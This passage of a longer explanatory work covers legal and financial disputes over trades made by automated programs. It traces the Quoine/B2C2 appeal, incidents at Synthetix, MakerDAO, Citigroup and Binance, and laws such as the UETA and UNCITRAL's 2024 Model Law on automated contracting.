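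Boonen passed this test fairly easily. He had never thought about borrowers whose positions an exchange might close, so he could hardly have planned to exploit them. But the majority also observed that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", from the failure of the Quoter Program to the trades, which is hard to reconcile with their own statement that a programmer doesn't have to foresee the details. The better reason he passed is that he had considered prices near 10 bitcoin possible in a very volatile market, though very unlikely.

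### Mance's reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed with the majority that Quoine's contract gave it no right to cancel and that the borrowers had made no mistake about a term, which ruled out the common-law defence. But he thought equity could deal with other mistakes if they were fundamental enough, and that the majority was asking the wrong question about knowledge.

He instead asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. If such a trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong with the computers, the contract should be voidable. A court could then reverse it, as long as this did not harm an innocent third party.

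Mance replied that the programmer test was itself artificial. The buyer of the hare skins knew the trade and what the skins were worth, so he knew that "per pound" was an error. The programmer test leaves out this kind of evidence. It requires a judgment about a price months in advance, before anyone knows when or why a trade will happen at that price. Boonen's program allowed for a market in which ether was worth 10 bitcoin, but no such market existed on 19 April 2017.

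Mance also did not think it strange to imagine a well-informed trader. Courts already interpret contracts by asking what a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood. In cases about dishonesty, they establish what the defendant knew and then judge his conduct by an objective standard. Mance's test also involves less guesswork than Quoine's imagined meeting, because the court only has to judge whether the error was obvious, not predict what the parties would have agreed.

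The majority's main objection, which applies to both versions, was that B2C2 and the borrowers had committed themselves to trades they could not check first and had not bargained for a right to review them. The majority saw no good reason for a court to give them "another last look". Mance disagreed. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought that choosing to trade by computer did not mean accepting everything a malfunctioning system might do.

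He also gave less weight to Quoine's carelessness. He reasoned that the same trades could have followed if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program, and the legal question would still need an answer. Quoine's errors counted against it, but he did not think they justified one side losing perhaps millions of dollars and the other gaining a windfall of the same size. Thorley saw the outcome as "the inevitable result of the way the parties have chosen to trade", not as a windfall.

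The older cases are a problem for Mance. In 1975 an English court refused to help a landlord who had forgotten to include a term in the lease requiring the tenant to pay part of the repair costs. The tenant had not known of the omission, and the judge asked why equity should disrupt a transaction if her conscience was clear when she made it. Singapore's judges quoted this with approval in the printer case. By that reasoning, equity should not disrupt B2C2's sale of the ether either, because B2C2's conscience was also clear when its program made the sale.

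Mance answered that it can also be unconscionable to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it. He relied on a 2004 judgment of his own about a man who bought a car and received a valuable number plate that the seller had left on it by mistake. The man refused to return the plate, and the court made him pay for it. But he had never bargained for the plate, whereas B2C2 had offered to sell ether at the price it received. The comparison therefore supports Mance's argument only if one already thinks B2C2's bargain should not count.

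### The email and the bitcoin already sold

The two views give very different weight to the email Boonen sent the morning after the trades, whose subject line referred to a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine said it proved that B2C2 knew there had been a mistake. The majority thought it came too late, because it showed only what Boonen believed after the contracts were made. They also counted it in his favour, because someone who had set a trap was very unlikely to have reacted that way.

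That is a fair inference about his plans in 2016. But the email also suggests that a competent trader would have suspected a breakdown just from looking at the trades, which is what Mance wanted to know. Boonen had testified that he thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance doubted that this thought could have lasted "more than a second", because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing had happened. He found it curious that Thorley's judgment did not mention the email. If Mance's question is the right one, Quoine should probably have won.

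The resale of the bitcoin is a harder problem for Mance's view. By the time Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's program had resold about 1,000 bitcoin, almost a third of the total, on other exchanges. Mance dealt with this briefly because nobody had argued that the sales prevented a reversal. Quoine had taken the bitcoin back from B2C2's account without disturbing the outside sales, so the risk fell on B2C2 rather than on the buyers on those exchanges.

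If B2C2 had sold 1,000 bitcoin at 1,200 dollars each and had to replace them at 1,250, it would have lost 50,000 dollars because of somebody else's password change. A court could prevent that loss by letting B2C2 hand over what it had received for those coins, or by making Quoine cover the difference, since equity lets courts attach conditions to a reversal. The resale therefore doesn't defeat Mance's approach, but he was too quick to say that the reversal would not harm B2C2. A few more hours' delay could have left much less bitcoin to return. Under the majority's rule, nobody has to work out these losses and remedies, because the trades bind both sides as soon as the programs match them.

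Before B2C2's offers appeared that night, Pulsar had paid other traders between 1.25 and 25 times the market rate. A reasonable trader would surely have suspected a breakdown at 25 times the usual price, but might have put 1.25 times down to thin trading that evening. Mance did not have to say where the line was, and he thought that fears about uncertainty in equity were exaggerated. But traders need to know within minutes whether they can safely resell what they have bought, even if judges may well be able to draw the line after a trial. American exchanges wrote percentage thresholds into their rules after 2010 for much the same reason.

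### Nostradamus and the missing programmer

A few weeks after the appeal hearing, Kelvin Low, a law professor in Hong Kong, and Mik criticised the trial ruling in *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess* (2019). Quoine drew the judges' attention to the article, and the majority replied to it.

One disagreement was about the contract. Low and Mik reasoned that if Quoine was not a party to the trades, it must have matched them as its customers' agent, so "irreversible" should mean only that customers could not withdraw their instructions. The majority replied that the operator of a messaging app is not its users' agent, and that the clause made filled orders irreversible. The critics' reading also gives the clause little effect, since a customer whose order has been filled has no instruction left to withdraw.

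Their objection to the programmer test is stronger. They wrote that it was unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future mistake as if he were Nostradamus. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer had noticed the same mismatch in timing in a commentary that the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted. They suggested treating the programmer's state of mind as continuing until the trade, unless somebody had changed the code in the meantime. The majority answered that the programmer needs to know only the kind of mistake, and that knowledge gained after writing the code also counts. A mistaken party can therefore win, at least in principle.

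Low and Mik had also complained that the trial judge confused knowledge with motive, turning mistake into a weak form of deceit. The majority did not really answer this, and their own test asks whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of a mistake. Mance pointed out that in ordinary common-law cases, knowing of the mistake and staying silent is enough. A firm that trades through a program therefore seems to have a defence that a human trader would not have.

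To show how unfair this could be, Low and Mik reversed the roles in the printer case, so that a human makes the mistake and a program benefits. Suppose a woman means to sell a printer for S$3,854 but lists it at S$66, less than 2 percent of the intended price, and a stranger's program buys it at once. If the stranger wrote the program to buy only goods listed at under 2 percent of their usual price, he must have expected to profit from other people's typing errors. The woman has a good chance of getting the printer back. But the test requires that "only" a mistaken person would accept such a price, and the stranger could argue that some people do give things away.

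If the buyer wrote his program to buy anything at least 20 percent below the usual price, it would buy the same printer, but he could truthfully say that most such listings are genuine bargains. The seller would probably lose because of a setting in a program she had never seen. Under Mance's test she would win in both cases, since anyone who knew the circumstances would recognise the error. Low and Mik favoured the imagined meeting that Thorley had rejected, which would give the same result. In their view, a party that automates its contracts gives up the right to know when it has made one, but should not gain immunity from the law of mistake.

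The test also depends on identifying the programmer. This was easy with B2C2, because Boonen had written nearly all the software, chosen the deep price himself and helped to run the firm. It would have been much harder with Knight Capital, because its failure resulted from several decisions between 2003 and 2012, and perhaps nobody involved knew enough to have the relevant state of mind. A firm that buys its software might argue that the supplier's programmers knew nothing about its market. Counting the knowledge of the person running the program helps only if that person understands what the program will do.

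The majority thought that the existing law could adapt to deterministic programs and left any more fundamental redesign to legislators.

### Four million dollars paid into court

B2C2 had asked for the bitcoin itself. In March 2019 Thorley ruled that it would have to accept damages instead, because bitcoin had become much more expensive since the trades and Quoine would have had to buy it at the new price. B2C2 was also a market maker rather than an investor, and its program had started selling the coins almost as soon as it received them.

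A separate hearing was to decide how much Quoine owed, but B2C2 asked for a payment in advance. It calculated US$4,186,047 from the average prices of bitcoin and ether on 20 April 2017, plus interest. Quoine used the day's lowest price for bitcoin and highest price for ether and arrived at US$3,712,227, which B2C2 was willing to accept as a basis. In September 2019 Thorley set the payment at 4 million dollars, without resolving a small dispute about interest.

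He ordered Quoine to pay the money into court by 30 September rather than to B2C2 while the appeal was pending, because B2C2 had no assets in Singapore and traded in a volatile market. Quoine could not afford it, but its lawyer said that its directors and Japanese parent company would provide the money. Quoine also had to pay B2C2's legal costs into court, about S$640,000 plus about £53,000 for its expert.

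Quoine could still argue that its contract limited its liability "for any cause whatsoever" to whatever the customer had paid for its services. If the limit applied, Quoine would have to pay B2C2 only a small sum for reversing trades worth millions. B2C2 replied that the clause did not cover Quoine's own breach of contract, and that if it did, Singapore's law on unfair contract terms would make it unenforceable. Thorley let Quoine choose when to argue the point, and Quoine chose the hearing on damages.

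Thorley had also found Quoine liable for breach of trust, but all five appeal judges rejected that claim because Quoine had never intended to hold its customers' bitcoin on trust and ran their accounts much like bank deposits. B2C2 had argued that the limit could not apply to a breach of trust, so that argument against the limit also failed.

The Block reported that the appeal ruling left Quoine liable for damages but did not fix an amount. B2C2 could also seek compensation for the profits it might have made by trading with the bitcoin since April 2017, but would need evidence from financial experts. On 25 February 2020, the day after the ruling, the two companies still had to decide how to settle, according to *Singapore Court Rejects Quoine's Appeal over Crypto Dispute* (Shome, 2020).

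## 2019 to 2026: zero bids, faulty price feeds and an overridden warning

The appeal ruling in the dispute between B2C2 and Quoine came almost three years after the trades. Most of the people who gained or lost money in later failures of rule-based software never got a ruling. One trader settled the same day, an exchange compensated many others, and the rest lost their money.

Several of these failures involved a price feed, which supplies a program with prices from an outside source. The camera dealer's program took its prices from her rivals' listings and could not distinguish a bargain from a typing error, a weakness that larger systems share.

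### A billion dollars in Korean won

Synthetix is a trading system that runs on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. Its customers trade tokens that follow the prices of other things, such as foreign currencies. They bought and sold sKRW, the token for the Korean won, at whatever price came from the system's price feed, known in cryptocurrency as an oracle.

Synthetix's oracle collected prices from several commercial services and threw out any that was far from the rest. In June 2019 one service began to report the won intermittently at 1,000 times its real value. The oracle should have discarded that price, but an earlier outage, which Synthetix had not noticed, had left only two services for the won. With no third price to compare, the oracle could not tell which of the two was wrong. Synthetix explained that day that the oracle had taken their average, which would have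 been about 500 times the true price.

A customer's trading bot bought sKRW at the normal price and sold it at the inflated one several times, making over $1 billion in less than an hour. If each round trip multiplied the money by 500, even a small account of $4,000 would grow to $2 million after one trip and $1 billion after two. Synthetix put the gain on some trades at 1,000 times, which doesn't quite match an average of the two prices.

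The profit consisted of tokens inside Synthetix, which could hardly have paid out a billion dollars. Its chief technology officer stopped the oracle from sending prices, which halted all trading and transfers, so the bot's owner could not move the tokens elsewhere.

*Synthetix Trader Rolls Back Broken Trades That Netted $1 Billion Profit* (Biggs, 2019) quotes Synthetix's founder, Kain Warwick, as saying that the bot was fully automated and that its owner learned from the news that its trades had made him a billionaire. The owner contacted Synthetix on Reddit, wanting to keep the roughly 30,000 dollars the bot had earned before the error. Synthetix paid him a bug bounty, a reward that software companies offer for reporting faults, and he reversed the trades.

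The bargain was easy to strike because the owner held a fortune he couldn't spend and had a smaller, honest profit to protect, while Synthetix had only one person to deal with. In a later pricing fault, several traders made about 36,000 dollars between them at the expense of the people whose collateral backed the tokens. Synthetix reported that Chainlink, which supplied price feeds, had offered to cover the loss.

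### Auctions with almost no bidders

MakerDAO is a lending system on the Ethereum blockchain. A borrower locks up ether in a "vault" and receives Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on the rules. In March 2020, the system dealt with a borrower whose collateral had become too small in roughly this way:

1. An oracle reported a lower price for ether, and the software compared each vault's collateral with its debt.
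2. If the collateral was too small, the software put it up for auction. The bidders were mostly bots, whose operators were known as keepers.
3. The keepers offered rising amounts of Dai until a bid covered the debt and a penalty.
4. They then competed by accepting less ether for the same amount of Dai, and the ether left over went back to the borrower.
5. If nobody improved on a bid within the time limit, that bid won.

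These rules set no minimum price, because competing bids were supposed to keep the price up. Suppose a vault held 10 ether, worth 115 dollars each, against a debt of 800 Dai. In a busy auction, ignoring the penalty, a keeper would have paid 800 Dai for about seven ether, and the borrower would have got three back. A keeper who made the only bid, for almost nothing, received all ten. The borrower lost three ether, worth 345 dollars, and MakerDAO was 800 Dai short.

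On 12 and 13 March 2020, as the pandemic and an oil price war disrupted markets, cryptocurrencies lost more than half their value in 36 hours. So many people tried to use Ethereum at once that fees rose sharply and transactions arrived late or failed. About four keepers were active, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). Technical trouble kept the one run by the Maker Foundation, which developed the system, from bidding properly for several hours. Another ran out of Dai. The other two began to bid fractions of a cent, and for a while nobody outbid them.

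The software started 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 vaults. According to cryptonewz (2020), a research team called whiterabbit examined 3,994 liquidation transactions and found that the buyer paid practically nothing in 1,462 of them, or 36.6 percent. These buyers took ether worth $8.325 million. The biggest vault lost 35,000 ether.

The borrowers bore only part of that loss, because they kept the Dai they had borrowed. MakerDAO put the unpaid debt at about 5.4 million Dai, which leaves about 2.9 million of the 8.3 million dollars. That is reasonably close to the estimate in The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) that borrowers got back up to 2.5 million dollars less than they would have if the auctions had worked.

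The Block treats the price feed's late updates as part of what went wrong, while MakerDAO thought they had helped borrowers by giving them extra time to add collateral. That was true for borrowers whose transactions got through, but the congestion that delayed the feed also delayed borrowers' transactions.

MakerDAO found too little evidence to say whether the zero bids were an attack. A keeper may have deliberately exploited the congestion, or may have written a bot that started low and raised its bid only when a rival appeared. The auction software treated both cases alike. Its designers had assumed there would be rival bidders, much as Quoine's designers had assumed a full order book when they wrote the rule for forced closures.

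### Who paid for the free ether

As MakerDAO's rules required in a shortfall, its software created new MKR and auctioned it for Dai, which made each existing MKR worth a little less. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, about 253 Dai each.

It had no such rule for the borrowers. In April one of them, Peter Johnson, brought a class action against the Maker Foundation in a federal court in California, which sent the dispute to arbitration in September. That month MakerDAO's MKR holders, who would probably have had to pay, decided not to compensate the borrowers.

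They were quicker to repair the auctions. They soon voted for settings better suited to a congested network and gave themselves the power to suspend auctions immediately. A report described by Crowdfund Insider also proposed restarting any auction that didn't attract at least three bids from at least two bidders. It is doubtful that this would have been enough in March, when two keepers were bidding next to nothing and could have met the requirement with three worthless bids between them.

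In 2021 MakerDAO replaced the auctions with a type in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys. A keeper can buy the ether immediately, and one who waits for a price near zero will usually lose it to another keeper who buys sooner. The new auctions still work only if at least one keeper can get a transaction through.

### 58 million in the wrong box

At Citigroup the software had plenty of limits and warnings, and a person looked at the order before it went out. On 2 May 2022 a trader at its London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of a sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the program prepared to sell about $444 billion of shares.

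Britain's two main financial regulators later fined the firm, and most of the details come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), issued by the Financial Conduct Authority. The trader did check the order, using a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price. That price came from an outside feed, which was not working, and the program used a default of −1 instead:

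58,000,000 × (−1) = −58,000,000.

The trader expected to see 58 million and saw it. The minus sign may even have looked right for a sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them. Citigroup's default for missing data happened to make the wrong number look right. An error message or a blank field would have been safer. B2C2's deep price was also a default for missing data, but it was so extreme that a person who saw it would have been suspicious.

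A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned "hard blocks", limits that a trader could not override. Most were "soft blocks", which a trader could dismiss all at once by choosing "Override soft warnings". The trader did so without reading to the end. One warning should have given the value of the whole basket, but because of the missing feed it showed only a message that the value could not be found. A final window then showed the true total of what remained, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

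| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | 444 |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | 248 |
| The execution system did not accept them | 7 | 7 |
| Other controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | 163 |
| They stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | 24.6 |

The execution algorithm divided each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. It worked as intended and limited the damage, selling only $1.4 billion of shares in almost 14 minutes. That was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes.

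The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. Its replacements received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on, while they phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader noticed the problem first, when a risk screen showed a position of minus $800 million and falling instead of plus $1.075 billion. Another monitoring team emailed about the orders 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled them.

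Citigroup lost 48 million dollars. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks, fined it another £33.9 million. Both regulators blamed the firm's controls far more than its trader. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The firm added one in London eleven days after the incident, set at 4 billion dollars. An order for 3.9 billion dollars, 67 times what the trader intended, would still pass that limit, so the firm also cut its limit for each share from 2 billion dollars to 250 million.

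Another control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since. Like Knight Capital's old code, the setting stayed in place after it was no longer needed, and nobody had a reason to check it before it failed. On 2 May the control stopped only eight orders.

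### Collateral valued from one order book

On 10 October 2025, the threat of an extra 100 percent American tariff on Chinese goods sent markets down. Cryptocurrency traders had borrowed heavily, and exchanges closed a record $19 billion of their positions in one day, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Most closures followed from a real fall in prices, but some at Binance, the largest exchange, were harder to justify.

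Binance let customers use various tokens as collateral for their trades. One was USDe, which its issuer, Ethena, designed to stay worth one dollar. Two others, WBETH and BNSOL, represented the cryptocurrencies ether and solana that customers had locked up to earn a return. A holder of WBETH could exchange it for ether at an official rate, so it should never have been worth much less than ether.

But Binance did not use the official rate to value it. The formula, which Binance (2025) set out in an announcement about changing it, was in effect

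value = 20% × (dollar price of WBETH) + 80% × (price of WBETH in ether × dollar price of ether),

with every price taken from Binance's own markets. Suppose that ether is at 3,500 dollars and one WBETH can be exchanged for one ether. If a few large sales on Binance push WBETH down to 500 dollars, or 0.14 ether, the formula gives

0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × (0.14 × 3,500) = 492 dollars.

A customer who had borrowed 15,000 dollars against 10 WBETH would appear to have 4,920 dollars of collateral instead of 35,000. Binance's software would close her position, and if it sold her WBETH in the same market, the price would fall further and put the next customer at risk. The new formula in the same announcement used only the official exchange rate and the dollar price of ether, so it would still value each WBETH at 3,500 dollars.

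The real prices were about as bad. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* puts WBETH's low at 430.65 dollars, while ether never fell below 3,435. BNSOL fell to 34.90, while solana's low was 168.79. USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance, but The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?* noted that it barely moved on other markets. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* concluded that exchanges had closed positions that would have stayed solvent at prices quoted elsewhere.

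Something similar happened to Pulsar in 2017, when Quoine's platform calculated a borrower's losses from its own thin order book. In both cases the customer's account looked insolvent, because Quoine had mispriced the debt and Binance the collateral. Binance had foreseen part of the problem. On 6 October, four days before the crash, it announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL at their official exchange rates. It brought the change forward to 11 October, but the crash came the day before.

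### Did Binance's prices cause the crash?

The timing of the crash doesn't support critics who blamed Binance for all of it. By Binance's account, prices across the market reached their lowest point at 21:20 or 21:21 UTC, and the three tokens lost their pegs only after 21:36. In January 2026 the exchange added that about 75 percent of the day's liquidations had happened before 21:36, according to cryptonewz's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure* (2026). Binance had an interest in these figures, which are its own, but a fault at 21:36 can't explain a low about 15 minutes earlier.

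Binance largely conceded the point for the remaining liquidations, which made up to a quarter of the total. According to MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026), Binance's review found that the formulas had given too much weight to the exchange's own order books.

USDe may also have worsened the crash independently of Binance's formula. Ethena backs it with ether and an equal bet against ether, so gains on one cancel losses on the other. When holders cash in their USDe, Ethena has to end the bet and release the ether, which can add to the selling. Pablo Azar and Jeff Garofano of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York argue in Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026) that this played a material part in ether's fall. Ethena's chief executive, Guy Young, blamed a single exchange whose price was out of line with much larger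 markets. Both explanations could be right, because theirs is about the price of ether and his is about the price of USDe.

When newer bids ran out that evening, Binance's software also matched sellers with old limit orders to buy tokens at tiny prices. Customers had placed these orders, some as long ago as 2019, and never cancelled them. ATOM reportedly traded below one cent, though the token was back at about 3.50 dollars two days later. These trades resembled the penny trades of 2010, except that the buyers had once hoped for such prices and had probably forgotten their orders.

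### Compensation from 21:36

Binance soon paid about 283 million dollars to customers, and the total later grew to more than 328 million. The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) lists two groups who qualified: customers who had used USDe, WBETH or BNSOL as collateral and suffered losses between 21:36 and 22:16, and others with verified losses from delays in moving money within Binance. The first group received the difference between the price at midnight UTC and the price at which Binance had liquidated them, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. If Binance had sold a customer's 10,000 USDe at 65 cents and the price was back at a dollar by midnight, she would get 3,500 dollars.

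The compensation did not cover a customer whose position Binance closed at 21:25 because bitcoin had fallen. Binance treated that as an ordinary loss, although order books were already very thin. Two days later it offered a further 300 million dollars to customers who had been forcibly liquidated and 100 million in cheap loans to institutions, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025). It called the 300 million a goodwill programme, so nobody had a right to a particular amount.

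Exchanges closed some traders' profitable positions. When a borrower's losses exceed his collateral and the exchange's insurance fund is empty, the exchange may close profitable positions on the other side. This is called auto-deleveraging. Suppose a trader owns 100 ether and has bet against 100 ether to protect herself from a fall in price. Ether falls from 4,000 to 3,500 dollars, and the exchange closes her bet. She keeps the 50,000 dollars the bet earned, but if ether then falls to 3,400, she loses 10,000 dollars that it would have covered.

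The largest episode of this kind occurred in October 2025, according to *Autodeleveraging* (2025). *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about 2.05 billion dollars of positions closed in this way on Hyperliquid, another exchange. These traders had borrowed no more than they could afford and their programs had made no error, but the exchange's rules allowed it to close their profitable trades to cover other traders' losses.

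### Do final trades make people careful?

| Incident | Remedy | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Quoine, 2017 | The exchange cancelled the trades, and the courts held it liable | Mostly Quoine |
| Synthetix, 2019 | The bot's owner reversed the trades for a bounty | Synthetix, which paid the bounty |
| MakerDAO, 2020 | None for borrowers | Borrowers and MKR holders |
| Citigroup, 2022 | None | Citigroup |
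| Binance, 2025 | Compensation for some customers | Binance and the other customers |

Nasdaq's Eric Noll argued in 2010 that firms would take less trouble to prevent errors if exchanges cancelled the resulting trades. MakerDAO built the same idea into its software, writing that the risk of dilution gives MKR holders a reason to govern responsibly. The holders first responded to the zero bids by changing the auction settings. Citigroup tightened its main limits within eleven days of losing $48 million. Synthetix, which got its tokens back in 2019, later had another pricing fault, but one repeat is weak evidence that recovering the tokens made it less careful.

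Citigroup's earlier history suggests otherwise. In May 2018 its staff sent an order to buy 2 million shares with no price limit, while the matching order to sell never reached the market, which cost the firm 2.7 million dollars. Its internal auditors and the PRA repeatedly criticised its trading controls over the next four years. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), traders in one part of the business changed a limit on order size 985 times in about a year without the required approval. Although the firm had borne the 2018 loss itself and received these warnings, London still lacked the block that New York had used since 2013. The loss may have been too small to worry a bank of that size.

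The argument also depends on the assumption that the person who loses the money could have prevented the error. MakerDAO's borrowers could not repair its auctions, though borrowing less would have helped them. If the minimum collateral was 150 percent of the debt, a vault with 10 ether and a debt of 400 Dai was safe until ether fell to 60 dollars, and it never went below about 88. But the extra collateral would have been a precaution against a fall in ether, not against an auction without bidders. The MKR holders could have set a minimum price, but they paid only for the unpaid debt.

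When transactions can't be reversed, people can also profit from looking for others' errors. The keepers who bid zero in March 2020 kept about $8 million worth of ether. Anyone who has written a bidding bot since then has had good reason to have it try bidding zero, and perhaps little reason to report a weakness in the auctions to MakerDAO.

Binance's payments suggest a way around part of the dilemma. A trade can stand, which protects a buyer who has already resold his tokens, and the company whose formula caused the trade can compensate the person who lost money. The company then has a reason to fix its formula. American exchanges could not easily have done this in 2010, because no single firm had caused the penny trades. Binance could because it had written the formula, run the market and closed the positions, and had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend. But it also decided for itself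 which losses were its fault, and a customer who wanted to challenge the 21:36 cutoff would have had to go to court or arbitration.

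## Laws on contracts made by automated systems, 1999 to 2026

Binance decided for itself which of its customers' losses to cover. By then, legislators had spent 25 years working on general rules for contracts made by programs. Early in that period they agreed on who a program's actions should be attributed to, but they still disagree about what should happen when a program does something that person did not expect.

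### An order for 1,000 widgets

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is a model law for American states. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer. The Act calls a program that works without human review an "electronic agent", but its official comments describe such a program as a tool. If a company's computer orders new stock whenever supplies run low, section 9 makes each order the company's own act.

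Under Section 14, as worded on the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* page, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. An American court would therefore have had little difficulty finding that B2C2 had a contract with the borrowers, even though nobody knew of the trades when they happened.

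Section 10, which appears in state law as, for example, the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets people cancel some mistaken orders placed with automated systems. Suppose a buyer wants 100 widgets but types 1,000 on a seller's website and sends the order before she notices, and the seller's program accepts it. She can cancel if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Once she learns of it, she must promptly tell the seller that she did not intend the order, and return any widgets or follow the seller's reasonable instructions. She loses the right to cancel if she has used the widgets or benefited from them.

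The drafters wanted to encourage sellers to add a confirmation screen. If the website displays "1,000 widgets" and the buyer has to approve the figure, she has had a chance to correct a mistake, so section 10 no longer protects her. The parties can't waive this rule, so a seller can't avoid it through its terms and conditions. The family in Dallas probably had no claim under a rule like this if Alexa did ask their daughter to confirm the dollhouse order.

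### Errors between two programs

Section 10 protects people who make errors while dealing with someone else's program, but not the program's owner. The customer who paid the 39-dollar price set by the camera dealer's program had made no error, and the dealer had not been dealing with anyone else's program. Under the official comments, an error by the program itself is a "system error" and is left to other rules.

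When two programs deal with each other, the Act's only rule on errors is a narrow one about security procedures. If two firms agree that their programs will repeat each order back before filling it, and one firm switches this check off, an order for 100 widgets might arrive as 1,000. The firm that kept the check running can then escape the mistaken order, provided the check would have caught the error. Without such an agreement, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. The judges in the Quoine case disagreed about that law, so an American court hearing the case could have used the Act to find that a contract existed, but not to decide whether it should stand.

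Section 10 is harder to apply to Low and Mik's imaginary printer seller, who mistyped her price in an advertisement and sold to a stranger's program. The section seems to fit, because the program gave her no chance to correct the error. But a court might well hold that she made the error when she wrote the advertisement, before she dealt with the program. If the court applied section 10 instead, she would not have to prove anything about what the stranger's programmer knew.

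### The 2005 convention and a stricter statute

In 2005 the United Nations adopted a convention on electronic communications in international contracts, with rules much like the American ones. Under article 12, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what the programs did. Article 14 lets a person who makes an input error on another party's automated system withdraw the mistaken part of the message, if the system offered no chance to correct it. Someone who orders 20 brackets and, by mistake, 1,000 widgets could withdraw the order for the widgets and keep the one for the brackets. The buyer must notify the other party as soon as possible and must not have gained any material benefit from the goods.

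The convention doesn't cover consumer purchases or trading on a regulated exchange. It would not have helped Citigroup, whose trader typed the wrong figure into the firm's own system and whose program then sold on stock exchanges. It would not have helped Pulsar either, because nobody there typed anything. Singapore is a party to the convention, according to a status table from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025).

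Some national laws went further. Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011), published by ICT Policy Africa, binds a party that uses an electronic agent even if the party did not review the agent's actions. But a party that deals with someone else's electronic agent is bound only if a person representing that party could have reviewed the terms beforehand. When both sides use programs, both rules apply to each side. On an exchange that matches orders faster than anyone can read them, the second rule could release both sides from contracts that the first would bind them to.

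### The person who uses the system

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Like the American Act, the Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that explains each article.

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" means a program still counts if somebody happens to be watching it, as B2C2's founders did during the day. The definition includes both deterministic programs and ones whose output nobody can predict exactly.

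Article 7 attributes a system's actions in this order:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A court may not refuse to attribute the action merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Earlier UN texts assumed that each party programmed or operated its own system, or had someone do so for it. The Model Law refers instead to the person who uses the system, because someone else may run the platform. To identify the user, a court can consider factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The action can be attributed to the user even if they didn't know what the system was doing. Other law then determines whether the user is liable.

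The drafters also considered a rule on what a party knows or intends when its program acts. One suggestion was to look at how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it went into operation, which is close to the test the Singapore judges had used. UNCITRAL left the rule out because legal systems differ so much in what they require, and preferred to let judges decide what matters in each case.

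### An optional rule for surprises

The Model Law's provision on unexpected actions, article 8, starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. It then makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an action by the system if all of these conditions hold:

- The two parties have not agreed otherwise.
- The action is attributed to a party to the contract.
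- That party could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The exception covers a system that works as designed but produces a surprising result, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. Typing errors fall under rules like article 14 of the convention instead.

Article 8 is optional. It appears in square brackets, and a footnote offers it to states that wish to legislate on the subject. The brackets were a compromise reached during drafting. Some participants thought existing law could handle unexpected actions by automated systems and that a special rule might disturb national contract law and established trade customs. Others thought some countries would find the rule useful.

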